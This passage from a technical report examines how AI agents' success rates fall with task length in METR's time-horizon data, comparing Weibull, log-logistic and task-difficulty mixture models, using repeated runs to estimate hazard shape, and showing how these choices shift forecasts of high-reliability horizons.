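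The human estimate is unrealistic for short tasks. With κ = 0.37 and a 50% horizon of an hour and a half, people would fail about 7% of ten-second tasks, and their 99% horizon would be less than a tenth of a second. People are far more reliable on trivial tasks, according to the research behind METR's reliability ceiling. Ord's point about combining people of different ability also applies, so 0.37 may partly reflect differences in ability among METR's participants.

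### Progress without a change of shape

Hamilton found that stronger agents had lower hazards overall, by orders of magnitude between the oldest and the newest, but found no clear trend in κ. The improvement came from the curve's other parameter, which sets its scale. Hamilton calls this parameter λ, while this report uses the horizon h to set the scale. In the February update, the scale estimates for GPT-5 and Claude Opus were similar to the human estimate, but the human κ was still lower.

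This fits Ord's 2025 observation that METR's 50% horizons doubled every 212 days and its 80% horizons every 213 days. If all horizons grow by the same factor, the failure curve stretches along the time axis but keeps its shape. For a Weibull curve, this means h rises while κ stays constant.

Doubling every horizon means halving the hazard at every point only if the hazard is constant, although Ord adds in the web version of *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* that this holds for any curve. With κ = 0.6, reducing the hazard by about a third at every point doubles every horizon, and halving it lengthens them all by a factor of 3.2. If Hamilton is right, the same improvement in horizons therefore requires a smaller reduction in hazard than it would under a constant hazard.

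Hamilton takes the missing trend in κ to suggest that the harder problem may be training agents whose hazard falls during a task as steeply as a person's, since increasing model size alone seems to lower the overall hazard. But he warns against relying on this, because each fit estimates two correlated parameters from limited data and the risk of overfitting is high. The weakest agents fail almost all but the very shortest tasks, so there is little data on how their success declines, and Hamilton regards the GPT-2 estimate as probably uninterpretable. This much noise could easily hide a real trend in κ.

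### Ord changes his mind

Ord accepted Hamilton's result within two weeks. He had treated a constant hazard as his null hypothesis, to be kept until evidence overturned it, and he wrote in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that it now had. He was convinced because κ was significantly below 1 for every agent, whereas if the true value were 1, the estimates should have fallen on both sides of it. He did not rely on the Weibull curve's better fit, because a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well as the special case it contains.

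The consistency across agents rules out chance results from a few of them as the explanation. It is weaker evidence about the agents themselves, because they all took the same tests, and anything in the tasks that flattens one agent's curve will tend to flatten the others. Differences in difficulty between tasks of equal length could flatten the curves, so a κ below 1 does not necessarily mean that any agent's hazard declines during a task.

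Errors in the human times could also flatten the curve. When METR records a 20-minute task as taking two hours, agents look better than they should on two-hour tasks. For Claude Opus 4.6, the Weibull horizons that Barry published for METR imply a κ of about 0.50 before his correction for noise in the human times and 0.66 after it. Without the public tasks, the corrected figure is 0.74. Barry stresses how uncertain the correction is, but these figures suggest that noise explains a good part of the gap between κ and 1, but not all of it.

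Ord's new position implies that agents do better than he had thought on tasks longer than their 50% horizon, and worse on shorter ones. Their 99% horizons are probably less than 1/70 as long as their 50% horizons. How much less depends heavily on κ, and Ord and Hamilton describe the same estimates of it differently. Hamilton puts leading agents between 0.6 and 0.9, while Ord describes agents as clustering around 0.6. For an agent with a 10-hour 50% horizon, a κ of 0.9 gives a 99% horizon of 5.4 minutes, and a κ of 0.6 gives 31 seconds.

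### Weibull or log-logistic

The Weibull and log-logistic curves both allow the hazard to fall instead of staying constant. Hamilton found that they fit METR's data about equally well, with the log-logistic very slightly ahead. Ord slightly favours the Weibull because he finds it more plausible in advance, and Hamilton also considers it the more natural account of how agents fail. The Weibull belongs to survival analysis and includes the constant hazard as a special case, whereas METR took the log-logistic from testing, where it does not describe the course of an attempt.

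That argument loses some of its force because the log-logistic curve can also come from a chain of steps. Jacob Hilton shows how in *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score*, named after a formula for ranking chess players. In Hilton's model, an agent fails if the hardest step in a task is too hard for it. The task draws one random number for each of its steps, the agent draws a quantity of numbers that represents its ability, and whichever side has the highest number wins. Any of the numbers is equally likely to be the highest. If the task draws n and the agent draws m, the agent wins with probability m/(m + n). When the number of steps is proportional to human time, this becomes

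S(t) = 1/(1 + t/h)

which is the log-logistic curve with β = 1. Its hazard falls because each further step is less likely than the last to be the hardest so far. For a 10-hour agent, it drops from 10% per hour at the start to 5% per hour after ten hours.

Using METR's code, Hilton found slopes between 0.71 and 1.13 for 14 AI systems, reasonably close to the predicted value of 1, and a slope of 0.56 for people. He suspects that most of the slopes are below 1 because the human times are noisy. He objects to the constant hazard on the grounds that agents can recover from small errors, but he concedes that his own model ignores failures on any step but the hardest. So preferring step-based explanations is not by itself a reason to favour the Weibull.

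### Where the factor of twenty comes from

Ord reports that the 99% horizon is a twentieth as long under the Weibull curve as under the log-logistic. The gap was less than fivefold in the earlier example of a 10-hour agent, but the two curves in that example had the same slope at ten hours. Curves fitted separately to real data can have different slopes.

Ord doesn't show his working, but fitted slopes from the same period can produce a ratio of that size. On the 170-task suite, Zhao found β between 0.88 and 1.11 for five leading agents. The next table varies only β, keeping the 10-hour horizon and κ = 0.6.

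| β | 99% horizon, log-logistic | 99% horizon, Weibull (κ = 0.6) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.83 (matched slopes) | 2.4 minutes | 31 seconds | 4.6 |
| 1.00 (Claude Opus 4.5) | 6.1 minutes | 31 seconds | 12 |
| 1.11 (GPT-5) | 9.5 minutes | 31 seconds | 18 |

A steeper log-logistic curve has fewer failures on short tasks, so its 99% horizon is longer. A small change in the Weibull curve's κ matters just as much. With β = 1, lowering κ from 0.6 to 0.55 raises the ratio of the log-logistic 99% horizon to the Weibull one from 12 to 22. The fitted slopes probably differ partly because the Weibull curve drops faster at the long end, so a few successes on very long tasks flatten the whole curve.

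The factor of twenty is therefore not constant. Barry's fits for Opus 4.6 were flat under both curves, and extending them to 99% success gives a horizon of about 19 seconds on the log-logistic and 8 seconds on the Weibull, a ratio of only 2.5. Both horizons are surprisingly short for an agent with a 50% horizon of more than 11 hours. Ord concluded that nobody knows which curve is right and that 99% horizons are therefore deeply uncertain.

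### The puzzle of Claude Opus 4.5

Claude Opus 4.5 had an excellent 50% horizon but only an average 80% horizon. A low κ produces a wide gap between the two, so after seeing Hamilton's preliminary results, Ord felt quite sure that Opus 4.5 would turn out to have a κ closer to the human value. But Hamilton's estimate of its κ was similar to those for other agents, while its scale parameter was similar to the human one. Ord said he was puzzled and suggested that there might be too little data to estimate any single agent's parameters reliably.

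METR's regularisation mistake may have contributed to the gap Ord was trying to explain, because METR corrected it only a month after he wrote. The mistake would have widened the gap by flattening the fitted curves. In Zhao's refits, which apply almost no regularisation, the slope for Opus 4.5 is unremarkable, ranking third of five leading agents on the original suite and in the middle of ten on the enlarged one.

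## The case that differences between tasks explain the curve

A curve with κ below 1 appears when some tasks are riskier than others, even if an agent's risk of failure never falls as it works through a task. Hamilton and Ord instead took such a κ to mean that the risk does fall. In November 2026, Zhao proved that success rates at different task lengths cannot distinguish between these explanations, and showed that running each task more than once can, under certain assumptions.

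### How constant hazards add up to a falling one

Demographers have known about this effect since at least 1979, when Vaupel, Manton and Stallard studied populations whose members differ in frailty, a fixed multiplier on each person's risk of death. The frailest people tend to die first, so the survivors are less frail on average than the original group. The population's death rate can therefore level off or fall even if no individual's risk does.

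Tasks can differ in the same way. Suppose an agent faces equal numbers of easy and hard tasks at every length, and its hazard is constant on each kind. Its half-life is 40 hours on easy tasks, a hazard of 1.7% per hour, and 4 hours on hard tasks, a hazard of 17% per hour.

| Human time | Success on easy tasks | Success on hard tasks | Success on all tasks | Hazard across all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
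| 0 hours | 100% | 100% | 100% | 9.5% per hour |
| 5 hours | 92% | 42% | 67% | 6.6% per hour |
| 10 hours | 84% | 18% | 51% | 4.4% per hour |
| 20 hours | 71% | 3% | 37% | 2.4% per hour |
| 40 hours | 50% | 0.1% | 25% | 1.8% per hour |

The overall hazard is the average of the two hazards, weighted by how many attempts of each kind are still going. Hard tasks make up half of the attempts at the start, 17% of the surviving attempts at ten hours, and almost none at 40 hours, so the average falls towards the easy tasks' 1.7%. In any mixture of constant hazards, the overall hazard falls at a rate equal to the variance of the hazards among the survivors, so it stops falling only when all the survivors have the same hazard.

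A Weibull curve through the success rates at 5 and 20 hours has a κ of 0.65, which is within Hamilton's range of 0.6 to 0.9 for leading agents. Zhao obtained a κ of 0.53 from simulated data in which every task had a constant hazard but the tasks varied more widely. In both cases, an agent that has survived ten hours is more likely to survive the next ten than it was to survive the first ten, because its task is probably an easy one.

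### How much tasks of equal length differ

This explanation works only if tasks of the same length vary greatly in difficulty, and METR's data suggest that they do. Among tasks with lengths near its horizon, METR's GPT-5 agent always solved about a third and never solved another third. If every task of a given length were equally hard, mixed results would be far more common.

Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across 26 agents. They used the shared-slope logistic curve to predict how often all of an agent's runs on a task would have the same outcome, assuming that runs were independent and that human time alone determined the chance of success. They predicted about 60%, but the actual figure was 83%. Some of this gap remained even after they gave each task its own difficulty, because a single difficulty score cannot capture an agent's particular strengths and weaknesses. Their statistical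 model therefore allows for correlation between runs by the same agent on the same task.

However, researchers at Princeton University report that agents able to solve a task often fail to do so consistently across runs, and that the gap between ability and consistency is substantial for every system they tested.

Differences in difficulty also complicate the meaning of an 80% horizon. Moss distinguishes a typical task, which has average difficulty for its length, from a task picked at random. Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of 10 hours on typical tasks, with a log-logistic slope of 1.5. Suppose also that half of all tasks are as hard as typical tasks five times as long, and the other half are as hard as typical tasks one-fifth as long. The agent's success rate on a random 10-hour task is still 50%, because the two groups balance. But its 80% horizon is 4 hours for typical tasks and only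 about 1.5 hours for random ones. The horizon for random tasks is shorter because, when success is already likely, unusual difficulty can lower the success rate more than unusual ease can raise it.

Moss found a much larger gap in METR's data. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the 80% horizon was 21 minutes on typical tasks and 0.8 minutes on randomly chosen ones, while METR's figure was 15 minutes. Moss concluded that METR's method produced a figure close to the typical horizon and so overstated 80% horizons roughly tenfold.

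Two people who had worked on METR's analysis disagreed with Moss in the comments on the post. Thomas Kwa said that METR's curve is closer to the random-task version, because METR fits it to all runs on all tasks of a given length and never calculates an average difficulty for that length. Alexander Barry added that differences between tasks make a curve flatter when it has no separate term for them. Moss agreed that calling METR's figure typical had been a mistake, but was not convinced that it was a random-task figure either.

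Barry built a similar Bayesian model that also used random tasks, and its 80% horizons for recent agents were about twice METR's. He suspected Moss's were so short because Moss included tasks whose human times were only estimates, and errors in those estimates look like differences in difficulty. Moss agreed this could explain the gap, and thought 80% horizons would depend heavily on prior assumptions until someone modelled the human times properly. The tenfold correction is therefore doubtful, though the distinction behind it is sound.

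### Why one curve fits many hazards

Zhao's first result is that every log-logistic curve with a slope β of 1 or less is a mixture of constant-hazard curves. The case β = 1 is easy to check. Let each task have its own constant hazard λ, and let λ vary across tasks according to an exponential distribution with mean 1/h. The average success rate is then

S(t) = ∫ e^(−λt) · h·e^(−λh) dλ = h/(h + t) = 1/(1 + t/h)

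with the integral running over all positive λ. This is METR's curve with a slope of 1, and also the curve that Hilton derived from his hardest-step model. Two quite different accounts of failure therefore predict exactly the same success rates.

A suitable mixture also exists for slopes below 1, but its formula is more complicated. None exists for slopes above 1, because the hazard of such a curve rises at first, which a mixture of constant hazards cannot produce. The slope is 1 or less whenever the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon. The agents in METR's original study broadly meet this condition, so their curves are consistent with a constant hazard on each task.

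Zhao then lets the hazard within a task rise or fall. A task's chance of success is

p = e^(−Z·(t/s)^k)

where s sets the time scale, Z is the task's frailty, which is higher for harder tasks, and k is the shape of the hazard within a task, read in the same way as κ. Zhao proves that some distribution of frailty turns this formula into a log-logistic curve with slope β if and only if k is at least β. For a Weibull curve, the condition is that k is at least κ.

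Mixing tasks of different difficulty can flatten the curve but never steepen it, so the fitted slope gives a minimum for k and no maximum. A curve with β = 0.8 could come from a falling hazard (k = 0.8), a constant one (k = 1) or a steeply rising one (k = 2). Hamilton's estimates therefore show only that k is at least 0.6 to 0.9, and more data of the same kind would not narrow the range.

When k is above β, the frailty distribution must have an infinite mean. This is plausible enough, because a task with a very large Z is one that the agent essentially never completes.

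### What a second run adds

Two independent runs of the same task both succeed with probability p², which equals e^(−2Z·(t/s)^k). Doubling the exponent has the same effect as multiplying t by 2^(1/k). Averaging over tasks gives Zhao's central formula:

(chance that two runs both succeed at length t) = S(2^(1/k) · t)

When human time is plotted on a base-2 logarithmic scale, the curve for succeeding in both of two runs is the single-run curve shifted sideways by 1/k. If the hazard is constant, completing a 10-hour task twice is as likely as completing a 20-hour task once. If the hazard rises within a task, the second half of a 20-hour task is riskier than the first, so two successes at 10 hours are more likely than one at 20.

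The table applies this to the earlier 10-hour agent with β = 0.83. Its single-run curve is the same in every row.

| Hazard within a task | Two runs of a 10-hour task both succeed | Task length with the same single-run success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Falling (k = 0.83) | 33% | 23 hours |
| Constant (k = 1) | 36% | 20 hours |
| Rising (k = 2) | 43% | 14 hours |
| Every task always or never solved | 50% | 10 hours |

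When runs of the same task agree more, the tasks must differ more from each other. Large differences between tasks flatten the overall curve, so each task's own curve must be steeper, with a higher k, to produce the same overall curve.

METR's description of GPT-5 allows a rough check. If GPT-5 succeeds about half the time on the third of tasks with mixed results, two runs will both succeed on roughly 40% of all tasks near its horizon. With the slopes Zhao fitted for GPT-5, a constant hazard would give 32 to 37%.

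The same reasoning applies to longer series of runs. Zhao cites Merlet Echavarría's *The Reliability Gap* (2026), which measured the task length at which four runs all succeed half the time. Averaged over agents, the ordinary 50% horizon was 2.33 times as long as this in METR's older data and 2.39 times as long in the newer data. Under Zhao's formula the ratio is 4^(1/k), so a constant hazard would make it 4, and the observed ratios correspond to a k of about 1.6. If all tasks of the same length were equally hard, a log-logistic curve with β = 0.83 would make the ratio about 7. Merlet Echavarría presents the shorter horizons as a gap in reliability, but they also show that an agent that has solved a task once is quite likely to solve it again.

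The estimate of k depends on several assumptions:

- **Runs of the same task are independent.** Runs launched together may share a technical fault or produce nearly identical output. They would then agree for reasons unrelated to difficulty, and k would look too high. Zhao therefore also compares only runs from different batches.
- **The spread of difficulty is the same at every task length.** If the mix of tasks changes with length, the estimate can be wrong in either direction.
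- **Decisions to rerun or exclude a task do not depend on how hard it was.** If they do, for example because staff rerun the hardest long tasks more often, the estimate can be biased.
- **The success rate across tasks follows a log-logistic curve.** The flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes is a departure from this. Dropping all tasks under 8 minutes, which removes much of that stretch, hardly changes Zhao's results.
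- **The human times are accurate.** In fact they are rough, and random errors in them generally make k look too low.
- **A task of t minutes behaves like the first t minutes of a longer one.** This is needed only to interpret k as the course of the hazard during a run.

Zhao proves that if the average hazard up to each point in a task never increases, the horizontal distance between the two curves is at least 1, even if the hazard doesn't follow a Weibull form. A distance reliably below 1 is therefore evidence against a constant or steadily falling hazard, though it doesn't show that the hazard rises everywhere.

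### Results from METR's repeated runs

Zhao applied the method to both of METR's public data releases, one for the original task suite and one for the enlarged suite. The analysis covers 33 agents in the older release and 20 in the newer one, each of which attempted at least 60 tasks more than once. Zhao counts an agent as leading if its 50% horizon is at least 100 minutes, which leaves five agents in the older release and ten in the newer one.

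A falling hazard would put 1/k above 1. In hundreds of combinations of agent and analysis, no 95% interval for 1/k lay entirely above 1. Zhao describes this as a failure to detect a falling hazard, which is weaker than evidence that the hazard does not fall. But many of the intervals for leading agents lay entirely below 1, pointing to a k above 1.

| Analysis | Older release | Newer release |
|---|---|---|
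| All tasks and all pairs of runs | 5 of 5 leading agents | 9 of 10 |
| Only pairs of runs from different batches | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Only tasks of up to 4 hours | 3 of 5 | 8 of 9 |
| Only tasks timed by human attempts | 3 of 5 | 0 of 10 |
| Only tasks with estimated times | not possible | 0 of 6 |

The clearest result comes from the older release, where pairs of GPT-5 runs from different batches give a 1/k of 0.30, with an interval from 0.12 to 0.54. The fitted slopes for o3 and GPT-5 in that release are also above 1. Under Zhao's theorem, this implies that k is above 1, and the inference doesn't require repeated runs. However, Zhao gives no intervals for those slopes.

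The newer release gives less clear evidence. When Zhao uses only tasks that people completed under timed conditions, none of the ten leading agents has an interval entirely below 1. This may be partly because fewer tasks make the intervals wider. By Barry's account, only about 5 of METR's 30 longest tasks have times from human attempts, so this restriction removes most of the tasks that strong agents fail. But the median 1/k across all the agents Zhao could analyse also rises, from 0.66 to 0.78 with human-timed tasks, and it is 0.98 with estimated times.

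Zhao suggests two possible causes, errors in the human times and a mix of tasks that changes with task length, but could not confirm either. Errors in the times don't easily explain the result for human-timed tasks, which should have more accurate times and therefore, by Zhao's analysis, a lower 1/k. A changing mix of tasks seems more likely, and it would cast doubt on the main analysis too.

The other main threat is that runs may agree for technical reasons. Zhao looked for extra agreement between runs launched together and found no sign of it, but the test would usually miss a correlation as large as 0.1. Bringing a leading agent's estimate back to a constant hazard would take a correlation of 0.26 to 0.65 in the newer release and 0.57 to 0.77 in the older one.

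The formula also predicts how often three runs will all succeed. This prediction conflicted with the two-run estimate for 5 of 20 agents in the newer release and 3 of 31 in the older one, but only one of those eight was a leading agent. The frailty model therefore seems to describe leading agents reasonably well. The two releases share 155 tasks and some runs, so they are not independent tests.

### Two readings of a k above 1

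A k above 1 may mean that the risk of failure rises during a run, for instance because small mistakes build up. It may also mean that difficulty grows faster than human time, so longer tasks are riskier from the first minute.

Suppose an agent completes 61% of 10-hour tasks and 14% of 20-hour tasks, and tasks of the same length are equally hard. A hazard that starts at zero and rises steadily, reaching 10% per hour after ten hours and 20% after twenty, would produce these rates. A constant hazard of 5% per hour on every 10-hour task and 10% per hour on every 20-hour task would produce the same rates. Both explanations give k = 2, and we cannot distinguish them using only a record of passes and fails.

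Splitting a long task into parts and giving each to a fresh agent should help if risk builds up during a run. It will help less if longer tasks are harder throughout, because each part will still be harder than an ordinary short task.

The size of the estimates may favour the second reading. With GPT-5's 1/k of 0.30 (a k of about 3.3), making a task of given frailty two and a half times longer would cut the chance of success from 90% to 10%. Under a constant hazard, the task would have to be 22 times longer for the same drop. Such a sharp drop resembles what the testing view behind METR's curve assumes, that a task is either within an agent's ability or beyond it. But errors that compound quickly could also produce one, and Zhao concludes that METR's data are consistent with both readings.

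### Experiments that count errors step by step

Several experiments instead track performance within a run, using artificial tasks with clearly defined steps. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave AI systems a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words. At every turn, the system received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge, and most systems did the first step almost perfectly. Yet even the best system in the main experiment, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its attempts.

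Sinha and colleagues investigated why accuracy declined by rewriting the record of the system's earlier answers to contain a chosen share of errors. Even when the record was correct, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, which they attribute to the length of the text. Adding errors lowered accuracy further. Long text reduced accuracy much less in larger systems, and the largest were almost perfect at turn 100 when the record was correct. But earlier errors still lowered the accuracy of larger systems.

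The reasoning versions of Qwen3, which are trained to reason before answering, had stable accuracy at turn 100 even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that such training makes systems focus on the task instead of continuing a pattern. Accuracy may also stay stable because these systems do not see their earlier reasoning and start afresh each turn.

Only part of this is relevant to k, because if one mistake ends the attempt, later mistakes cannot affect the success rate. Earlier errors can steepen the failure curve only when an attempt can still succeed after a mistake that makes further mistakes more likely. This may be common in real work. Sinha and colleagues read failed runs from three more realistic agent benchmarks and judged that agents were repeating or building on their own errors in about 20% of failures on GAIA (general research questions),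 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (simulated household chores). They warn that these judgements are subjective.

The risk can also rise for one part of a job but not another. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had a small system, Qwen3-8B, process a ledger of 400 records. For each record, it had to update a counter, do a simple addition and flag any code it had already seen. The hazard for spotting repeated codes rose from 0.2% per step in the first half to 1.1% in the second. The hazard for addition showed no clear trend, and the counter was never wrong in 8,000 steps.

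Errors rose partly because the task's design made later steps harder, even though they looked the same as earlier ones. Codes that reappeared after 150 or 300 records could occur only late in the ledger, and they were harder to recognise. The system missed codes that reappeared after 5 or 40 records about as often in the second half of the ledger as in the first. False alarms also became more common as the list of earlier codes grew.

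Serval also tested whether the system could recover from an error. When he added 10 to the counter in the system's earlier answer, the system carried the error forward in all 20 trials. But when each new message included the correct value, it returned to the right count within two steps in all 20.

In *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models*, Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested the same kind of task at many lengths, a comparison that METR's data lack. They asked systems including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to shift every letter in a string, add long numbers or multiply strings of symbols from quantum mechanics, all without tools. Success fell faster than exponentially in all 19 combinations of system and task, so a constant hazard fitted badly. A stretched exponential, or Weibull curve, with a shape above 1 fitted best in 14 of them. Differences in difficulty cannot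 explain the faster fall, since they only make a curve flatter.

Splitting the work also helped. Gemini 2.5 Pro could multiply strings of about 80 symbols with 50% success. Dividing the problem into two parts raised that length to 136 symbols, and three parts raised it to 155. Under a constant hazard, splitting would have made no difference. But the experiment doesn't show that risk rises from one step to the next, because a long string might make every symbol harder, including the first.

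Other experiments on unaided calculation disagree about whether risk grows with length. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, found that GPT-4o solved 78% of puzzles that needed 10 rearrangements of a list but 34% of those that needed 30. A constant risk of error at each step would have given 47% for the longer puzzles. They attribute the difference to a risk that grows with each step, but inferred this from overall success rates. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, propose a possible mechanism in which small inaccuracies inside a system accumulate until they cross a threshold and produce a wrong answer.

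By contrast, *AI-rithmetic* (2026) found that the risk of one type of carrying error in long addition was often constant and independent each time the error could occur, though not for every system. Hou and colleagues counted any error in an addition as a failure, so both results can be right if other kinds of error become more common in longer sums.

Most of this evidence comes from calculations that an agent would normally do with a computer program. On the rearrangement puzzles, Guo and colleagues found that access to tools raised success rates from 17–42% to 76–94%. METR's agents can also write and run code, so the errors that build up in unaided calculation may explain little of why they fail on long software tasks.

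## How the failure curve and the growth trend change the forecast

A forecaster can work out how much the choice of failure curve matters without knowing why agents fail. They fix the growth trend, choose a task length, and compare the date when the best agents' 50% horizon reaches that length with the date when their 99% horizon does.

### The lag between 50% and 99% success

Suppose horizons double at a steady rate and the failure curve keeps its shape. The 99% horizon is then always the same fraction of the 50% horizon, so it follows the same growth trend a fixed number of doublings behind. That number is log₂(h₅₀/h₉₉), where h₅₀ and h₉₉ are the two horizons:

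- Constant hazard: 6.1 doublings
- Log-logistic: log₂(99)/β, or 6.6/β doublings
- Weibull: 6.1/κ doublings

For the 10-hour agent, the lag is 8.0 doublings under the log-logistic model (β = 0.83) and 10.2 under the Weibull model (κ = 0.6).

Converting doublings into months requires a doubling time. The Information reported in November 2026 that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, according to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*. At that rate, horizons at higher success rates trail the 50% horizon by these amounts:

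| Success rate | Constant hazard | Log-logistic (β = 0.83) | Weibull (κ = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 6 months | 9 months | 10 months |
| 95% | 14 months | 18 months | 23 months |
| 99% | 22 months | 29 months | 37 months |
| 99.9% | 34 months | 43 months | 57 months |

These lags apply to tasks of any length. Under the Weibull curve, agents that complete 99% of ten-hour tasks arrive 37 months after agents that complete half of them, and the lag is the same for 100-hour tasks. The choice of curve shifts the forecast date by about four months at 80% success, 15 months at 99% and almost two years at 99.9%.

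Choosing a curve doesn't remove the uncertainty, because the lag also depends on the curve's slope. On the Weibull curve, Hamilton's range of κ for leading agents gives lags from 37 months at κ = 0.6 to 24 months at κ = 0.9. On the log-logistic curve, the slope of 1.11 that Zhao fitted for GPT-5 gives a lag of 22 months, and the slope of about 0.6 implied by Claude Opus 4.6's published horizons gives 40 months.

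Mahendrakar argued in *Three hazards under one horizon* (October 2026) that the trend in 50% horizons barely depends on the failure curve, but that high-reliability forecasts do depend on it. The calculation above supports this, since curves fitted to the same results cross 50% at nearly the same task length.

### What happens if the shape changes

The lag stays constant only if the shape of the failure curve does. If κ fell from 0.6 to the human value of 0.37, the Weibull lag would grow from 10.2 doublings to 16.5, or from 37 months to 59. If this happened while 50% horizons rose from 10 hours to 800, the 99% horizon would be 31 seconds at both the start and the end.

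Whether that is bad news depends on how κ falls. Agents might stop failing late in long tasks while their record on short tasks improved at the usual pace. The 99% horizon would then keep doubling every 3.6 months, and the lag would grow only because the 50% horizon had grown faster. If the whole fall in κ took two years, 50% horizons would double every 1.8 months over that period. Someone watching only the 50% trend would see growth speed up and might not realise that the failure curve had changed shape.

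METR expects the true horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend to the 50% horizon, because the 50% and 80% trends are so similar. Ord's doubling times for the two were 212 and 213 days in 2025. But the 80% horizon is a weak check on the 99% horizon, because on a Weibull curve any change in κ shifts the 99% lag by 3.7 times as many doublings as the 80% lag. A fall in κ from 0.6 to 0.5 would add about half a doubling to the 80% lag, which is easy to miss among noisy estimates, and two doublings to the 99% lag.

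The gap between the 50% and 80% horizons may be widening in more recent models. The pseudonymous forum user tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, listed METR's figures for o3 as 1 hour 32 minutes at 50% success and 20 minutes at 80%, and for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes and 25 minutes. For Claude Opus 4.6, METR's standard fit gave 12 hours and 1 hour 10 minutes. The 80% horizon was therefore 2.2 doublings behind the 50% horizon for o3, 2.5 for GPT-5 and 3.4 for Opus 4.6. Extending each log-logistic curve to 99% success puts the 99% horizon 7.3, 8.1 and 11.1 doublings behind the 50% horizon.

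This is only weak evidence, because METR measured the first two agents on its older suite and a few failures on very easy tasks flattened the Opus 4.6 curve. METR's expectation would also fail at the highest success rates if agents have a reliability ceiling like the one Barry tested, because they would never reach 99.9% success, however long their 50% horizons became.

### Growth trends that fit equally well

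So far the growth trend has been a straight line on a logarithmic scale. If d is the release date and h the 50% horizon, exponential growth means

log₂ h = a + b·d

and the doubling time is always 1/b. Adding a term c·d² with c above zero makes growth superexponential, meaning that each doubling takes less time than the one before.

In *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, published in February 2026, Moss fitted four growth trends to the results from METR's enlarged suite: an exponential and a quadratic, as above, a power law, which can bend either way, and an S-curve, which levels off. All four described the existing data about equally well, but they gave very different dates for the 50% horizon to reach a month or 125 years. Moss connects the 125-year horizon with the AI Futures Project's forecasts of fully automated coding. The table gives mean dates, with 95%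 intervals in brackets.

| Growth trend | One-month horizon | 125-year horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |

The S-curve almost never reached a one-month or 125-year horizon. The mean dates from the other three span ten months for the one-month horizon and 31 months for the 125-year horizon. Moss warns that the intervals are too narrow because the analysis treats the human times as exactly known.

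A "month" here seems to mean about 730 hours, counting nights and weekends. A working month is 167 hours, five doublings beyond the roughly five-hour horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, which was released in November 2025. At Moss's doubling time of 4.3 months, models would reach a working-month horizon around September 2027, a year before the date in the table.

Moss also tried a trend in which the horizon becomes infinite on a particular date. The estimate of that date reproduced Moss's prior assumption, so the data contained no information about it. The fitted power law bent upwards, which is some evidence against growth that gradually slows, but only if a power law is the right form.

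Thomas Kwa objected in the comments that METR's data go back to 2019, and that the more curved trends would probably fit the early years badly. He guessed that a straight line and a slightly accelerating power law would fit best over the whole period. Moss refitted all four trends to the combined data and still could not tell which fit best, but found that growth sped up around the middle of 2024, a kink that is hard to fit with a single smooth trend.

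### How the two choices interact

In Moss's forecasts, the growth trend also affects the lag between 50% and 80% success. For randomly chosen one-month tasks, the lag is 25 months under exponential growth and 14 months under quadratic growth. For 125-year tasks, it is still 25 months under exponential growth but falls to 12 under quadratic growth. The lag spans the same number of doublings in every case, but later doublings take less time under quadratic growth.

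The 25 months are probably too long, because they amount to almost six doublings, whereas the Weibull curve with κ = 0.6 has fewer than three doublings between the 50% and 80% horizons. Barry also doubted Moss's very short 80% horizons for other reasons. But the pattern holds for any failure curve. The next table gives the lag between 50% and 99% success under four growth trends, measured from the date when the 50% horizon reaches the chosen length.

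| Growth trend from that date | Constant hazard | Log-logistic (β = 0.83) | Weibull (κ = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 7 months | 43 months | 56 months | 71 months |
| Doubling every 4.3 months | 26 months | 34 months | 44 months |
| Doubling every 3.6 months | 22 months | 29 months | 37 months |
| First doubling in 3.6 months, each later one 10% faster | 17 months | 20 months | 24 months |

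Rapid growth makes the choice of failure curve less important. The three curves give forecasts 28 months apart in the first row and seven months apart in the last. If growth levels off, the choice matters more, because a ceiling on the 50% horizon also limits the 99% horizon, and that limit depends on the curve. If the 50% horizon never passes 1,000 hours, the 99% horizon never passes 14.5 hours under a constant hazard, four hours on the log-logistic curve or 52 minutes on the Weibull curve.

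### The case for a plateau

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-shaped growth trend to METR's horizons for 15 leading agents, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025. The formula is

h = γ · σ(δ₁·d + δ₂)

where σ is the same S-shaped function as in METR's regression, but now describes growth over time instead of failure on longer tasks. The parameter γ is the ceiling. Growth is fastest at the inflection point, which the fit placed on 6 June 2025. Kwa and colleagues had also considered a trend of this kind, but reported an inflection far in the future.

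Ge and colleagues do not publish the ceiling, but we can estimate it. Because σ equals one half at the inflection, the ceiling is twice the curve's height there. METR's horizon was 92 minutes for o3, released in April 2025, and 110 minutes for Grok 4, released in July. A straight line between them passes through about 103 minutes on 6 June, the inflection date, and the fitted curve is typically within about five minutes of the data. The ceiling is therefore roughly 200 minutes, or 3 hours 20 minutes.

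METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, nearly five hours, was already above the ceiling when the preprint appeared in February 2026, although the estimate's interval extended below it. For the later Opus 4.6, even the lower end of the interval that Cotra reports, 5.3 hours, is well above the ceiling.

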